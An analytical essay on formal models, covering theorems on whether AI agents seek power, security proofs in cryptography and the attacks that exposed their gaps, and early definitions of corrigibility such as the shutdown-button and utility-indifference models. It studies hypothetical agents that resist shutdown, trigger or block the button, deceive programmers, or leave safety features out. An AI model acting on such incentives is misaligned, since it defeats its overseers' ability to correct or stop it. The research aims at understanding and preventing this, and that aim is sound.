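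Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made this argument in reply to a story about planets. In the story, one group insists that planets follow a simple mathematical rule and wrongly guesses that they move in circles, but its successors eventually find the right rule. Ngo answered that planets are unusually easy to formalize. He argued that people who studied happiness or successful startups the same way might spend years on elegant equations based on unjustified simplifications, while others made progress by trying things out.

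In 2025, an anonymous critic quoted Ngo's reply in the comments on an essay by Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations. The critic added that for every simple model that predicts a complex system well, vastly more look similar but fail, and that only experiments can tell them apart. The critic most wanted to know in which respects AI models behave like agents at all. Ngo wrote in the same comments that his position had since changed dramatically and that he would now treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. His earlier argument still deserves a test, and the best test case is a set of theorems about whether AI agents will seek power.

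### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. A destroyed robot can't fetch coffee, make paperclips or cure a disease, so whatever a robot is trying to do, it has a reason to survive. Stephen Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) made the idea well known. Their other examples include gaining resources and information, and preventing people from changing one's final goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) observes that many of these count as forms of power.

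If the idea is right, people can predict, without knowing what an AI agent wants, that it will have a reason to survive and therefore a reason to stop its operators from switching it off. Skeptics replied that AI systems need not share the human instinct for power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) tried to clarify this dispute in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by proving theorems about Markov decision processes.

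They defined the power of a state as the value an agent could attain from there if it acted optimally, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward available from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because power should reflect only what the agent can still influence. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

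Suppose an agent stands at a junction with two exits. One leads to a shutdown state, where it stays forever. The other leads to a corridor, from which the agent can enter room A, B or C and stay forever. Let the reward of each state be an independent random number between 0 and 1.

In the shutdown state, the agent receives the same reward r at every later step. These rewards add up to rγ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor in front gives r. Since r is 1/2 on average, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2. From the corridor, the agent can pick the best of three rooms. The highest of three such random numbers is 3/4 on average, so the corridor has a power of 3/4.

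A very patient agent, with γ close to 1, can ignore the single reward it gets in the corridor. It will head for whichever of the four final states has the highest reward, which is the shutdown state only a quarter of the time.

### What "most" counts

The theorems don't depend on these particular random numbers. Any four different rewards, such as 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. Six of these put the 9 on shutdown and 18 put it on one of the rooms. If a reward function makes shutdown optimal, you can swap the rewards of shutdown and room A to get one that makes room A optimal, and you can do the same with B and C. Each reward function that favors shutdown therefore has three counterparts that favor avoiding it.

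Turner and colleagues generalized this argument by comparing the futures available from two states. A future here is a record of how often the agent visits each state, with later visits counting for less. Suppose that swapping the names of some states turns every future available from the first state into one available from the second. The second state then offers at least as many options. They proved that it also has at least as much power for "most" reward functions and that, under a further condition, moving there is optimal at least as often as moving to the first.

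"Most" refers here to rearrangements. For any reward function, at least as many of its rearranged versions favor the state with more options as favor the other. The theorem doesn't cover how often programmers write such reward functions or how often training produces them. A designer who deliberately gives shutdown a reward of 9 has picked one of the six exceptions, which is consistent with the theorem. Predicting what a real agent will do requires the bridging assumption that its goal resembles a random draw from the 24 rearrangements.

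*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) shows how odd this assumption can be. Thorstad imagines choosing whether to help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values the outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. These numbers also have 24 arrangements, and a crime has the highest value in 18 of them. It doesn't follow that he was lucky to turn out law-abiding, because his values weren't assigned at random. Thorstad thinks the same is true of a reasonably well-trained, intelligent AI system.

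The count also depends on how the modeler divides the world into states. Thorstad proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland contains nine states in which the agent could settle, the example has 12 final states, and the best one is in Dreamland in three quarters of the arrangements, so most reward functions now favor going there. If the theorem is a good guide to behavior, engineers can make agents safe by adding enough harmless states of this kind.

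A defender of the theorem could reply that a clever agent would see that the nine states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad sympathizes with this reply, but it relies on knowing something about what agents care about. The theorem was attractive because it seemed not to need such knowledge.

### From keeping options to seizing control

Even if the counting argument predicts behavior, people have drawn stronger conclusions from it than it supports. Turner and colleagues wrote that agents which maximize average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They only conjectured that such agents would also gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad points out that the argument for catastrophe needs the stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

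Thorstad traces part of the gap to Bostrom, who inferred from the usefulness of certain goals that many agents would probably pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent with several goals might not seek power for similar reasons.

The word "power" is also confusing. In the formula, it means the ability to achieve whatever goals an agent has, which need not come at anyone's expense. An agent that wants to save the whales has more of this power when it is running than when it is shut down. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that disempowering people could even reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer other agents to interact with.

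These objections show that the theorems don't establish the danger, but the danger could still exist. Thorstad's positive evidence is weaker than his criticism. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up cancer research, and it refused. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent would do in the middle of a long task.

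### Tarsney's partial defense

Tarsney agrees that the existing theorems are too narrow to support Bostrom's claim. They assume the agent maximizes a discounted sum of separate rewards for each step, or faces a particular kind of environment. But he thinks there is some truth in the claim, and he proves a more general version.

His agents maximize expected utility and can assign any utilities to the final outcomes. To represent ignorance about what an agent wants, he draws its utilities at random. Every assignment of utilities is as likely as any rearrangement of it, none is ruled out, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all the outcomes. He measures a position by the set of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about from there.

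A random agent is more likely to choose a position that offers everything another does and something more. Survival roughly fits this description, because a living agent could usually get the results of its own death by doing nothing. If a position extends the agent's possibilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly choose it. It will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

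Real choices are rarely this simple, since almost every action gives up some possibilities to gain others. Tarsney proves that no way of ranking all positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. With four possible outcomes, his proof compares two positions. In one, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other three are then equally likely. In the other, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, and the others have a probability of 1/6 each. The table gives the agent's best chance of an outcome it likes:

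| | Can rule out one outcome | Can favor one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that dislikes only one outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent that likes only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the first position, while one that is hard to please prefers the second. We therefore have to know something about such agents' goals to predict which position they will treat as more powerful. Alvim and colleagues found the same with information leaks, which designers can rank only once they know what the adversary wants.

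The exception is near-absolute power, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome with near certainty is in an excellent position whatever it wants. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is a better guide to behavior if future AI agents have a good chance of gaining such power. It may be of little use if they have many competitors, since seeking power is then risky and means giving up other things they value. He also thinks a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. But he doesn't argue that the goals of actual AI systems will be anything like random.

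### Trained agents

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to bring training into the theory in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider every reward function consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, then put the agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or avoid doing so. Reward functions that differ only in states the agent never visited fit the training rewards equally well, so Krakovna and Kramar can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a recurrent state, which is one the agent can keep returning to.

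In their model, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once. Suppose that reward is 20, a recurrent state pays 1 at every step, and γ is 0.9. Staying in the recurrent state is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the agent shuts down. After the swap, shutdown is worth 1 and staying is worth 200, so the agent avoids shutdown. With γ at 0.99, staying is worth 100 even before the swap, so the agent avoids shutdown under both reward functions. As agents become more patient, a larger share of the goals that fit their training lead them to avoid shutdown.

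This theorem applies to real agents only if training is equally likely to produce each goal, because otherwise a large share of goals need not mean a high probability. An experiment that Thorstad describes gives some reason to doubt that assumption. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they moved it to places with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. As Krakovna and Kramar suppose, training had not determined the agent's goal. But the agent learned a goal that correlated with reward during training, rather than an arbitrary one that fit the data. We can't tell whether trained agents will avoid shutdown without finding out which goals training tends to produce.

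Turner and Prasad Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the theory to agents that need not be even approximately optimal, since trained agents may not be. It requires only that an agent be retargetable, which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect its choices. In the junction example, an agent might compare two randomly chosen final states of the four and go to the better one. Averaged over the 24 arrangements, it still avoids shutdown three quarters of the time, as does an agent that picks one final state at random. The theorem therefore covers many more kinds of agent, but it still counts possible goals without showing which ones are likely.

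### Turner's later doubts

In an online discussion, Ngo had argued with Turner about the first set of theorems. He thought the optimal policy in anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, and that studying it was misguided. If evolution had found the optimal policy for humans, people would probably be born knowing an enormous amount. Ngo could also predict that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft*, would not take over the world, although he knew almost nothing about optimal play.

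Turner compared his model to the spherical cow in the physicists' joke, where you start with a simple shape and then work out which features of real cows you need to add. Ngo replied that some simple models make people understand a subject less well, and that Turner had given no reason to think his was one of the useful ones.

Turner later wrote in a note added to the discussion that Ngo had been "very right" and that not listening to him had been "a serious error". In his Alignment Forum post about the retargetability paper, he also criticized the 2021 paper for treating reward as what an agent tries to get. Developers use reward to adjust a network during training, and the resulting network may not pursue reward at all. He still finds the theorems informative about systems that make decisions based on the results, such as how many diamonds they will end up with. But he doubts anyone will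 look back and say AI alignment would have failed without them.

Another safety researcher disagreed with that last judgment and thought people might use Turner's formalization to build systems whose power-seeking stays within safe limits. When explaining instrumental convergence to people at DeepMind, the researcher had also often referred them to the 2021 paper, because a formal conference paper suited that audience better than Omohundro's 2008 essay. But a paper with proofs may also convince readers of more than it proves, because the mathematics makes it easy to overlook the assumption about how goals arise.

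### "Premature" and "unnecessary" formalization

By then, Turner's work had come up in a debate about whether alignment researchers formalize too soon. Shimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, wrote that "what matters is deconfusion, not formalization". Deconfusion means thinking about a concept until you can discuss it without talking nonsense. A reader replied that if you can't formalize a concept, you may still be confused about it, and gave Turner's work on power as an example of formalization that followed from deconfusion. Shimi answered that Turner's definition was very promising, but people couldn't yet apply it clearly to every convergent goal.

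The reader, who was defending formal work, then said that a formalization could unkindly be called "premature" if it doesn't fully capture the concept, and "unnecessary" if it captures nothing useful. The reader suspected that Shimi would call Turner's work premature, but admitted that this might misstate his view. The reader also thought attempts at formalization were worth making, because they test whether you understand a concept as well as you think you do. Shimi called this an excellent summary and agreed with almost all of it, but added that researchers can make useful progress on a concept without formalizing it completely.

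Later events support the reader's defense up to a point. Thorstad could invent Dreamland because Turner and colleagues had stated exactly what they were counting, and Turner could say precisely which of his assumptions had been wrong. An informal essay on power would have been harder to criticize this way. But further work on the formula could not have shown what kinds of goals trained networks have.

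### Can anyone run the experiment?

In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) gives a reason for doing theory first: "I can't do experiments on powerful agents, because they don't exist." Waiting until they exist would hardly be safe. Altair compares the work to the theory of computation, much of which Alan Turing developed in 1936, without experiments and before modern computers existed.

Several readers were unconvinced. The anonymous critic pointed out that researchers already have humans and language models to study, and argued that a theory of agents that explains nothing about either is unlikely to be right about their successors. Others doubted the comparison with Turing because they thought he had been trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics. Mateusz Bagiński was more sympathetic, but noted that agents might turn out to be more like other complex systems than like computation. People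 can prove some neat results about such systems, but they also have to observe and simulate them.

Altair replied that the aim was indeed a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After more than three years of work, there wasn't yet a theory to test. Cole Wyeth, another participant, gave an example in which theory had already guided an experiment. He had predicted that language models could, without extra training, imitate an idealized predictor called the universal distribution reasonably well, and he reported that they apparently can.

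Altair is right that tests on today's systems can't directly show what much more capable ones will do. But the weakest step in the argument about power-seeking is the assumption about which goals training produces, and researchers can test that assumption on current agents. They could train many agents on the same task from different random starting points, then let each choose between shutting down and entering one of several new rooms. If the agents' goals are like random draws, more of them should avoid shutdown with nine rooms than with three, and a large Dreamland should attract most of them. If training favors particular goals, the number of rooms should matter much less than what is in them.

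Existing shutdown experiments on language models don't separate these explanations, partly because the researchers told the models to finish a task that shutdown would interrupt (Thorstad 2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*). A better experiment would give the agents no such instruction and vary the number of options separately from their content. But agents that ignored the number of options in that experiment might still behave differently if they had a real chance of near-absolute power, the case in which Tarsney's argument is strongest. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment as agents became more capable, and look for a change before any agent had that chance.

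## Do proofs hold for real systems? Attacks on proved cryptography

Nobody has yet tested whether theorems about power-seeking describe trained agents. Cryptographers get this kind of test all the time, because people attack the systems their proofs are about. When an attack succeeds, cryptographers can usually work out which step between the definition and the working system failed.

### Three attacks

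SSL, the forerunner of today's TLS, protected web traffic. A browser chose a secret, padded it to a fixed format and encrypted it with the server's RSA key. The padded block had to begin with the bytes 0 and 2, and many servers returned an error message if it didn't. In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that these error messages were enough to recover the secret.

RSA encrypts m as mᵉ mod n, where e and n are public. An attacker who intercepts this number can multiply it by sᵉ, for any s, to get an encryption of sm mod n. If the server accepts the result, the attacker knows that sm mod n begins with the bytes 0 and 2, and so lies in a narrow range. This rules out most candidates for m. After about a million attempts with different values of s, only one candidate is left.

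This attack didn't refute a proof, because nobody had proved the padding secure against an adversary who can submit ciphertexts for decryption. Cryptographers had defined that stronger kind of security years earlier. Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, notes that they considered unrestricted attacks of this type contrived until such attacks harmed real systems. SSL servers were giving the adversary this kind of help, one yes-or-no answer at a time. The engineers had relied on too weak a definition, and the stronger one described their servers better, although it had seemed unrealistic.

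**SSH, 2009.** Administrators use SSH to log in to remote computers. In 2002, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre proved that several variants of its encryption protect privacy and authenticity. Seven years later, Albrecht, Paterson and Watson recovered plaintext from OpenSSH, a widely used implementation. Their attack also applied to one of the proved variants.

Each SSH packet begins with an encrypted length field. The receiver decrypts this field, waits for that many bytes, and only then checks the authentication tag. An attacker can take a block from the middle of an earlier message and send it as the start of a new packet. The receiver treats the first four bytes of the decrypted block as the packet's length. The attacker then sends one byte at a time until the receiver returns an error. The number of bytes sent reveals the length, and therefore four bytes of the secret message. OpenSSH rejected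 implausible lengths, so the attack worked only about once in 260,000 attempts, and each failure ended the connection.

The 2002 proof was correct and allowed the adversary any strategy, but its model assumed that the receiver handled whole packets, which left out the behavior that leaked information. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, describe a similar gap in the usual definitions of shared-key encryption, in which the adversary submits a whole message before seeing any ciphertext. A smartcard may return each encrypted block immediately, so an attacker can choose the next block in response and break some schemes that have security proofs.

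When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a fresh key. In 2005, researchers at Stanford proved that the key stays secret and that both sides agree on it. The router's third message tells the phone to start using the key, and the router resends it if it receives no reply. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found that when this message arrived again, many phones reinstalled the same key and restarted their packet counter. An attacker could cause this by blocking the phone's reply.

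The counter supplied the nonces, which must never repeat under the same key. After the counter restarted, the phone encrypted new packets with the same random-looking bits as old ones. Anyone who knew the content of an old packet could work out those bits and read the new packet.

The attacker never learned the key, so the Stanford proof's guarantees still held. The encryption method had also been proved secure, but that proof assumed that nonces don't repeat. Nobody had proved that the handshake met this assumption, because the definition of a secure handshake didn't cover when a device installs the key.

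### Proofs about simplified systems

Koblitz and Menezes recount that in 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that TLS's method of adding an authentication tag and then encrypting was secure, and he assured users that current implementations were safe. His model left out the padding. Two years later, Canvel and three colleagues showed that a server took a different amount of time to reject a message with bad padding than one with a bad tag. They could recover plaintext by altering ciphertexts and timing the replies.

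The designers of TLS 1.1 made servers check the tag even when the padding was wrong. This left a small time difference, which they thought was too small to exploit. In 2011 Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton proved that TLS 1.1 met a new definition of security, but warned that their proof assumed all rejections look alike. In 2013 Paterson and Nadhem AlFardan published an attack that used the time difference.

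The proof for Bluetooth covered a slightly different protocol from the one devices used. Two devices exchange points on a curve, and each multiplies the point it receives by its own secret number to get a shared key. Each device then displays a six-digit code, and the owner compares the two codes to detect whether anyone has altered the exchange. In 2009, Yehuda Lindell published what he described as a rigorous proof of security. In his version, the code depended on both the x and y coordinates of each point, while real devices calculated it from x alone.

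In 2018 Biham and Neumann exploited the difference. An attacker intercepts both points and changes each y to 0, which doesn't affect the code. Under the curve's addition rules, a point with y = 0 added to itself gives zero, so every even multiple of it is also zero. If both secret numbers are even, which happens a quarter of the time, both devices compute a key of zero, so the attacker knows the key. In Lindell's version, the owner would almost certainly have seen two different codes.

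### What the failures say about proofs

The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes had been criticizing such proofs for years. In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), they argued that the theorem-proof style of pure mathematics is often of limited relevance to cryptography and leads to confusing papers. They particularly dislike the word "proof", because it makes outsiders think that a system is certainly secure and that they needn't read the reasoning. They prefer "argument", which invites questions. But they still see value in proofs, which make designers state things precisely and rule out some attacks so that testers can concentrate on others.

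Koblitz and Menezes also point out that the proof itself can be wrong, apart from any problem with its definitions, models or assumptions. They list ten important examples, seven of them from the leading Crypto and Eurocrypt conferences. One is the 1994 proof for OAEP, a padding method that resists Bleichenbacher's attack. Nobody noticed the gap in that proof for seven years. Another scheme, OCB2, appeared in 2004 and became an international standard in 2009, but nobody found practical attacks on it until 2018. Koblitz and Menezes blame the pressure to publish and the habit of putting proofs in appendices that reviewers don't have to read.

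Oded Goldreich, a theorist who helped develop the field's foundations, wrote *On Post-Modern Cryptography* in reply to their original paper. In his view, the important change in the 1980s was in what people proved, not in their use of proofs. Earlier designers had also shown that their schemes met security definitions, but those definitions required only properties such as hiding the key, which didn't ensure that the message was protected. When the schemes failed, people blamed the proofs instead of the definitions.

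Goldreich also thinks rigor matters more in cryptography than in other fields, because the adversary acts after the designer has finished and will look for something the designer didn't expect. The designer therefore can't rely on intuition about likely attacks, and should make assumptions only about the adversary's computing power, not its strategy.

The SSH proof followed this advice and still missed the attack, because it had restricted what the adversary could send to the receiver. That restriction was easy to overlook because it seemed to be part of the description of SSH. So leaving the adversary's strategy open is not enough, and someone also has to check the description against the software.

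A definition can also become inadequate after people adopt it. The standard definition of a secure digital signature, from 1984, requires that nobody be able to forge Alice's signature on a new message. Koblitz and Menezes imagine an online lottery in which Alice signs her chosen number. Under some schemes that meet the definition, Bob can create a key that makes Alice's existing signature look like his, and then claim her prize. In 1984 people thought of digital signatures as a replacement for handwritten ones and had no reason to worry about this attack. In 2015 researchers found the same weakness in a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates to websites. The weakness would have let an attacker get a valid certificate for any site, but the designers fixed it before release.

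Koblitz and Menezes are right that Krawczyk's assurance went beyond his theorem. It is harder to say how much protection proofs give in general, because we can't tell from Koblitz and Menezes's list of failures how many proved schemes survived, and Goldreich gives no figures for his claim that schemes based on intuition have failed far more often.

Rogaway takes a position between the two. He holds that definitions "always embed a model" and so are always subject to its limits. He is therefore more tolerant than Goldreich of models that everyone knows are unrealistic.

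### Random oracles

The best-known of these is the random-oracle model, which Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway popularized in the 1990s. Many schemes use a hash function to scramble their input, and the model replaces it with a public random function H. Everyone, including the adversary, can query H on any input x, and each new input gets a fresh random answer. Designers prove the scheme secure in this setting and then use an ordinary hash function in place of H.

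Hashing a message before signing it makes RSA signatures harder to forge. Without hashing, a signature on m is a number s with sᵉ mod n = m, so a forger can pick s first and calculate the message it signs. With e = 3 and n = 33, for example, the number 2 is a valid signature on the message 8. If the signer signs the hash H(m) instead, the forger needs a message whose hash equals sᵉ mod n. When H is a random function and n is large, the forger can't realistically find one.

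Ran Canetti, Goldreich and Shai Halevi constructed a signature scheme that is secure in this model but insecure with every real hash function. In a simplified version, the signer treats each message m as a program and runs it with m itself as input. If the program outputs the message's hash, H(m), the signer reveals the secret key. When H is random, no program can predict its value on a new input, so the signer almost never reveals the key. But a real hash function is a program, so an attacker can submit its code as the message and receive the key.

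Nobody would build such a scheme for ordinary use. Goldreich replies that a contrived counterexample often clarifies a conceptual problem better than a realistic one, and that what looks contrived in one setting may be natural in another. He would keep the model as a sanity check but abolish it as a standard for judging security, because too many people mistake security in the model for actual security.

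Koblitz and Menezes, who are critics of provable security, defend the random oracle model. They wrote that more than two decades of study had produced only contrived failures. By the end of 2018, about 300 articles had "without random oracles" in the title, and some of the schemes designed to avoid the model were more complicated and easier to attack. For example, one variant of RSA signatures that avoids random oracles lets Bob steal Alice's lottery prize, which he can't do with ordinary RSA signatures that use a fixed public exponent e.

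Their defense became weaker in 2025, when Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov attacked a standard type of proof system used in practice. For any choice of hash function, they could build a computation for which the system accepts a false result, though the computation still has to be specially made.

Rogaway thinks proofs in both the random-oracle model and the standard model are real proofs about unrealistic models. Idealizations can still differ in risk. Koblitz and Menezes suggest that a good hash function has no visible structure for an attacker to exploit, while the points used in Bluetooth pairing have two coordinates. The attack on Bluetooth pairing exploited that structure, which Lindell's proof had ignored.

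### When the assumption fails

In all these attacks, the mathematical problem behind the system was still hard. Anthropic used AI to discover results about such a problem itself, and published them on November 30, 2026.

Many new encryption schemes rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A typical problem is to recover a list of secret numbers from many linear equations, each with a small random error. Without the errors, school algebra would recover the secret. Structured versions generate many equations from a few numbers, which makes keys smaller but may give attackers a pattern to exploit. The US standards agency NIST chose structured lattices for ML-KEM, which establishes shared keys, and ML-DSA, which signs messages. Both are meant to resist quantum computers.

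Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm that solves some structured problems much faster than expected when they are extremely large. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), gives the running time as n^O(log n), where n is the size of each structured component and the number of components stays fixed. Cryptographers had expected the time to grow roughly exponentially in n.

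The O hides a constant, which makes a great difference at practical sizes. Suppose an older attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and a new one takes n^(20 log₂ n). These formulas are invented for illustration, but they show the pattern:

| n | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2²⁰⁰⁰ |
| 65,536 | 2³²⁷⁶⁸ | 2⁵¹²⁰ |

The new attack easily outperforms older attacks at the largest size but is useless at the smallest. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain security by adding components. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break their smallest versions with the new attack, so the older attacks still need far less computation. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) tells people who use the standards to do nothing for now. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remains confident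 in its standards.

CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether that will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. Some of the theory behind structured lattices was already in doubt. In June, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) argued that an influential 2012 security proof starts from an assumption about "ideal lattices", a highly structured kind, and that no expert would now recommend relying on that assumption. But Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for them.

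None of this affects the definition of secure encryption. If someone broke ML-KEM's underlying problem, engineers would look for a replacement that met the same definition. CIRG recommends designing systems that can swap schemes quickly, and combining schemes based on different mathematics. Both are easier when everyone agrees on what a replacement has to do.

Assumptions also differ in how much testing they have had. In 2013 cryptographers proposed a powerful tool called multilinear maps and soon based many other schemes on it. Koblitz and Menezes report that researchers refuted all four versions of its main assumption. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a newer lattice-based signature scheme that no production system was using. Goldreich and his critics agree that cryptographers should prefer simple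 assumptions that many people have tried to break.

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were in "the underlying mathematics" and unrelated to the lattice results, but didn't name the algorithms. That wording suggests failed assumptions rather than failed definitions, though outsiders can't check this without the details. The day before, Shafi Goldwasser, who helped define semantic security and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, argued that the field's foundations are not crumbling. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) says confidence should come from systems surviving attacks and adapting to new ones.

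### How cryptographers repaired the failures

After Bleichenbacher's attack, the designers of SSL and TLS kept the old RSA padding and told servers to hide whether it was correct, which was hard to do reliably. Nearly twenty years later, researchers found that the attack still worked on many major sites, including Facebook and PayPal. TLS 1.3 dropped RSA key exchange.

In 2010, Paterson and Watson published a new model in which the adversary can deliver a message a few bytes at a time, and proved a different mode of SSH encryption secure in it. For WPA2, manufacturers first stopped devices from reinstalling keys. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger then built a model that included key installation, and in 2020 proved the corrected protocol secure in it. Each new model covered a known attack but may not cover others discovered later.

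TLS needed a larger change. Rogaway (2016), in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, criticizes a definition of shared-key encryption that he and three colleagues had published in 1997. The definition covered only privacy, but users assumed that encryption would also reject forged messages. It didn't provide a way to authenticate information that must stay readable, such as the address on a packet. It also required good random bits, which programmers often failed to supply. The later definition of authenticated encryption fixed all three problems, and TLS 1.3 allows only schemes of this kind. Rogaway thinks it succeeded partly because it was easier to use correctly. But it replaced random bits with nonces, and devices can get those wrong too, as happened with WPA2.

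Leaks through timing, power use and radiation have been much harder to define. Some theorists have tried to cover them all by assuming that an attacker learns at most a certain share of the key, such as half its bits. Koblitz and Menezes object that an engineer can't know whether a real device stays below that limit. They consider a general definition hopeless and recommend specific countermeasures, although these can conflict. For example, adding dummy steps to a calculation hides its timing, but an attacker who can cause errors in the device may identify the dummies, because an error in one doesn't change the result. Engineers work on these leaks without an adequate definition, but they still use the ordinary definitions to choose the device's algorithm.

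## Does the model match the agent? Attempts to define corrigibility

Corrigibility is an AI agent's disposition to let its operators correct it or shut it down, and not to undermine their ability to do so. Researchers wrote the first definitions before any agent was capable enough to resist, so they had no equivalent of the test that cryptographers get when somebody breaks a system built on a wrong model. Language models now work as agents, so researchers can start to compare the definitions with real systems.

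### Four requirements and a button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) requires at least four things of a corrigible agent. It should tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It should not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least tell the programmers about the failure. And it should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other systems, so any agent it creates must be corrigible too.

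Because of instrumental convergence, an agent with almost any goal has a reason to violate these requirements. Soares and colleagues considered two obvious remedies and rejected both. One is to penalize deception and manipulation. The agent would still gain by misleading its programmers, so it would look for ways to do so that the penalty doesn't cover. They compared the penalty to a cooling element added to a toaster that burns bread. The other remedy is to make the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it learns from people. Suppose its programmers tell it to maximize people's inner satisfaction, whatever that turns out to be. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and then resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

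They then narrowed the problem to a single shutdown button. They didn't expect anyone to attach such buttons to real agents, and meant the button as a small model for studying corrigibility in general. In this model, the agent takes an action, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent takes a second action. The programmers have a utility function U_N, which is a first and possibly flawed attempt to state their goals, and another, U_S, which rewards shutting down. They want to combine these into one function U so that the agent

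- shuts down if they press the button,
- has no incentive to stop them from pressing it,
- has no incentive to press it or to get them to press it,
- builds other agents only if those obey shutdown commands too, and
- otherwise maximizes U_N.

The list leaves out parts of the informal concept. It covers lying to the programmers only if the lie affects the button, and it doesn't directly require the agent to report a broken safety measure.

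The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and gives a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 from its ordinary work and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. If shutdown is worth 4, the agent expects 7 if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it gives up 1 unit of work to block it. If shutdown is worth 20, the agent expects 15 if it leaves the button alone and 20 if it makes sure that somebody presses it. It might even do harm deliberately to alarm the programmers into pressing it. A shutdown reward of exactly 10 would remove both incentives, but only until the utility the agent expects from its work changed.

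### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A very intelligent AI could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. An AI indifferent to the explosion would have no reason to do so.

Soares and colleagues adapted this idea to the button. If nobody presses it, the agent's utility is U_N. If somebody does, its utility is U_S + f(a), where a is the agent's first action and f is a correction term:

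f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

The correction adds the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. In the example where shutdown is worth 4, f is 10 − 4 = 6, so the agent expects 10 whether or not the button is pressed and won't give up any utility to change the probability of a press. It still shuts down on command, because the correction doesn't depend on its second action.

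Soares and colleagues proved that this agent chooses its first action to maximize E[U_N | not pressed; a]. It therefore acts as if nobody will ever press the button, which causes two problems.

Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop when somebody presses the button would delay the work slightly, reducing the agent's expected utility by 0.01. If the agent leaves this feature out, pressing the button will cause a disaster that U_S values at −1,000. But the correction rises by enough to cancel the disaster, so the agent expects 10.01 without the feature and 10 with it. The agent will therefore leave the feature out to avoid even a slight delay, however bad the disaster.

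In the other problem, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching is worth 5. The agent could also build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] is 10, and the agent builds the arm. If the coin lands tails, the agent shuts down but is compensated as if the coin had landed heads. For the same reason, the agent would remove a device that pressed the button after heads. A formula meant to stop the agent from interfering with the button therefore gives it reasons to cause some presses and prevent others.

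Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem. The machinery problem looked harder, because an agent that behaves exactly like a maximizer of U_N until somebody presses the button can't use resources to keep the button working. They also admitted that U_S is hard to write. If somebody presses the button when the agent is halfway through constructing a building, it isn't obvious whether the agent should stop immediately or make the site safe first.

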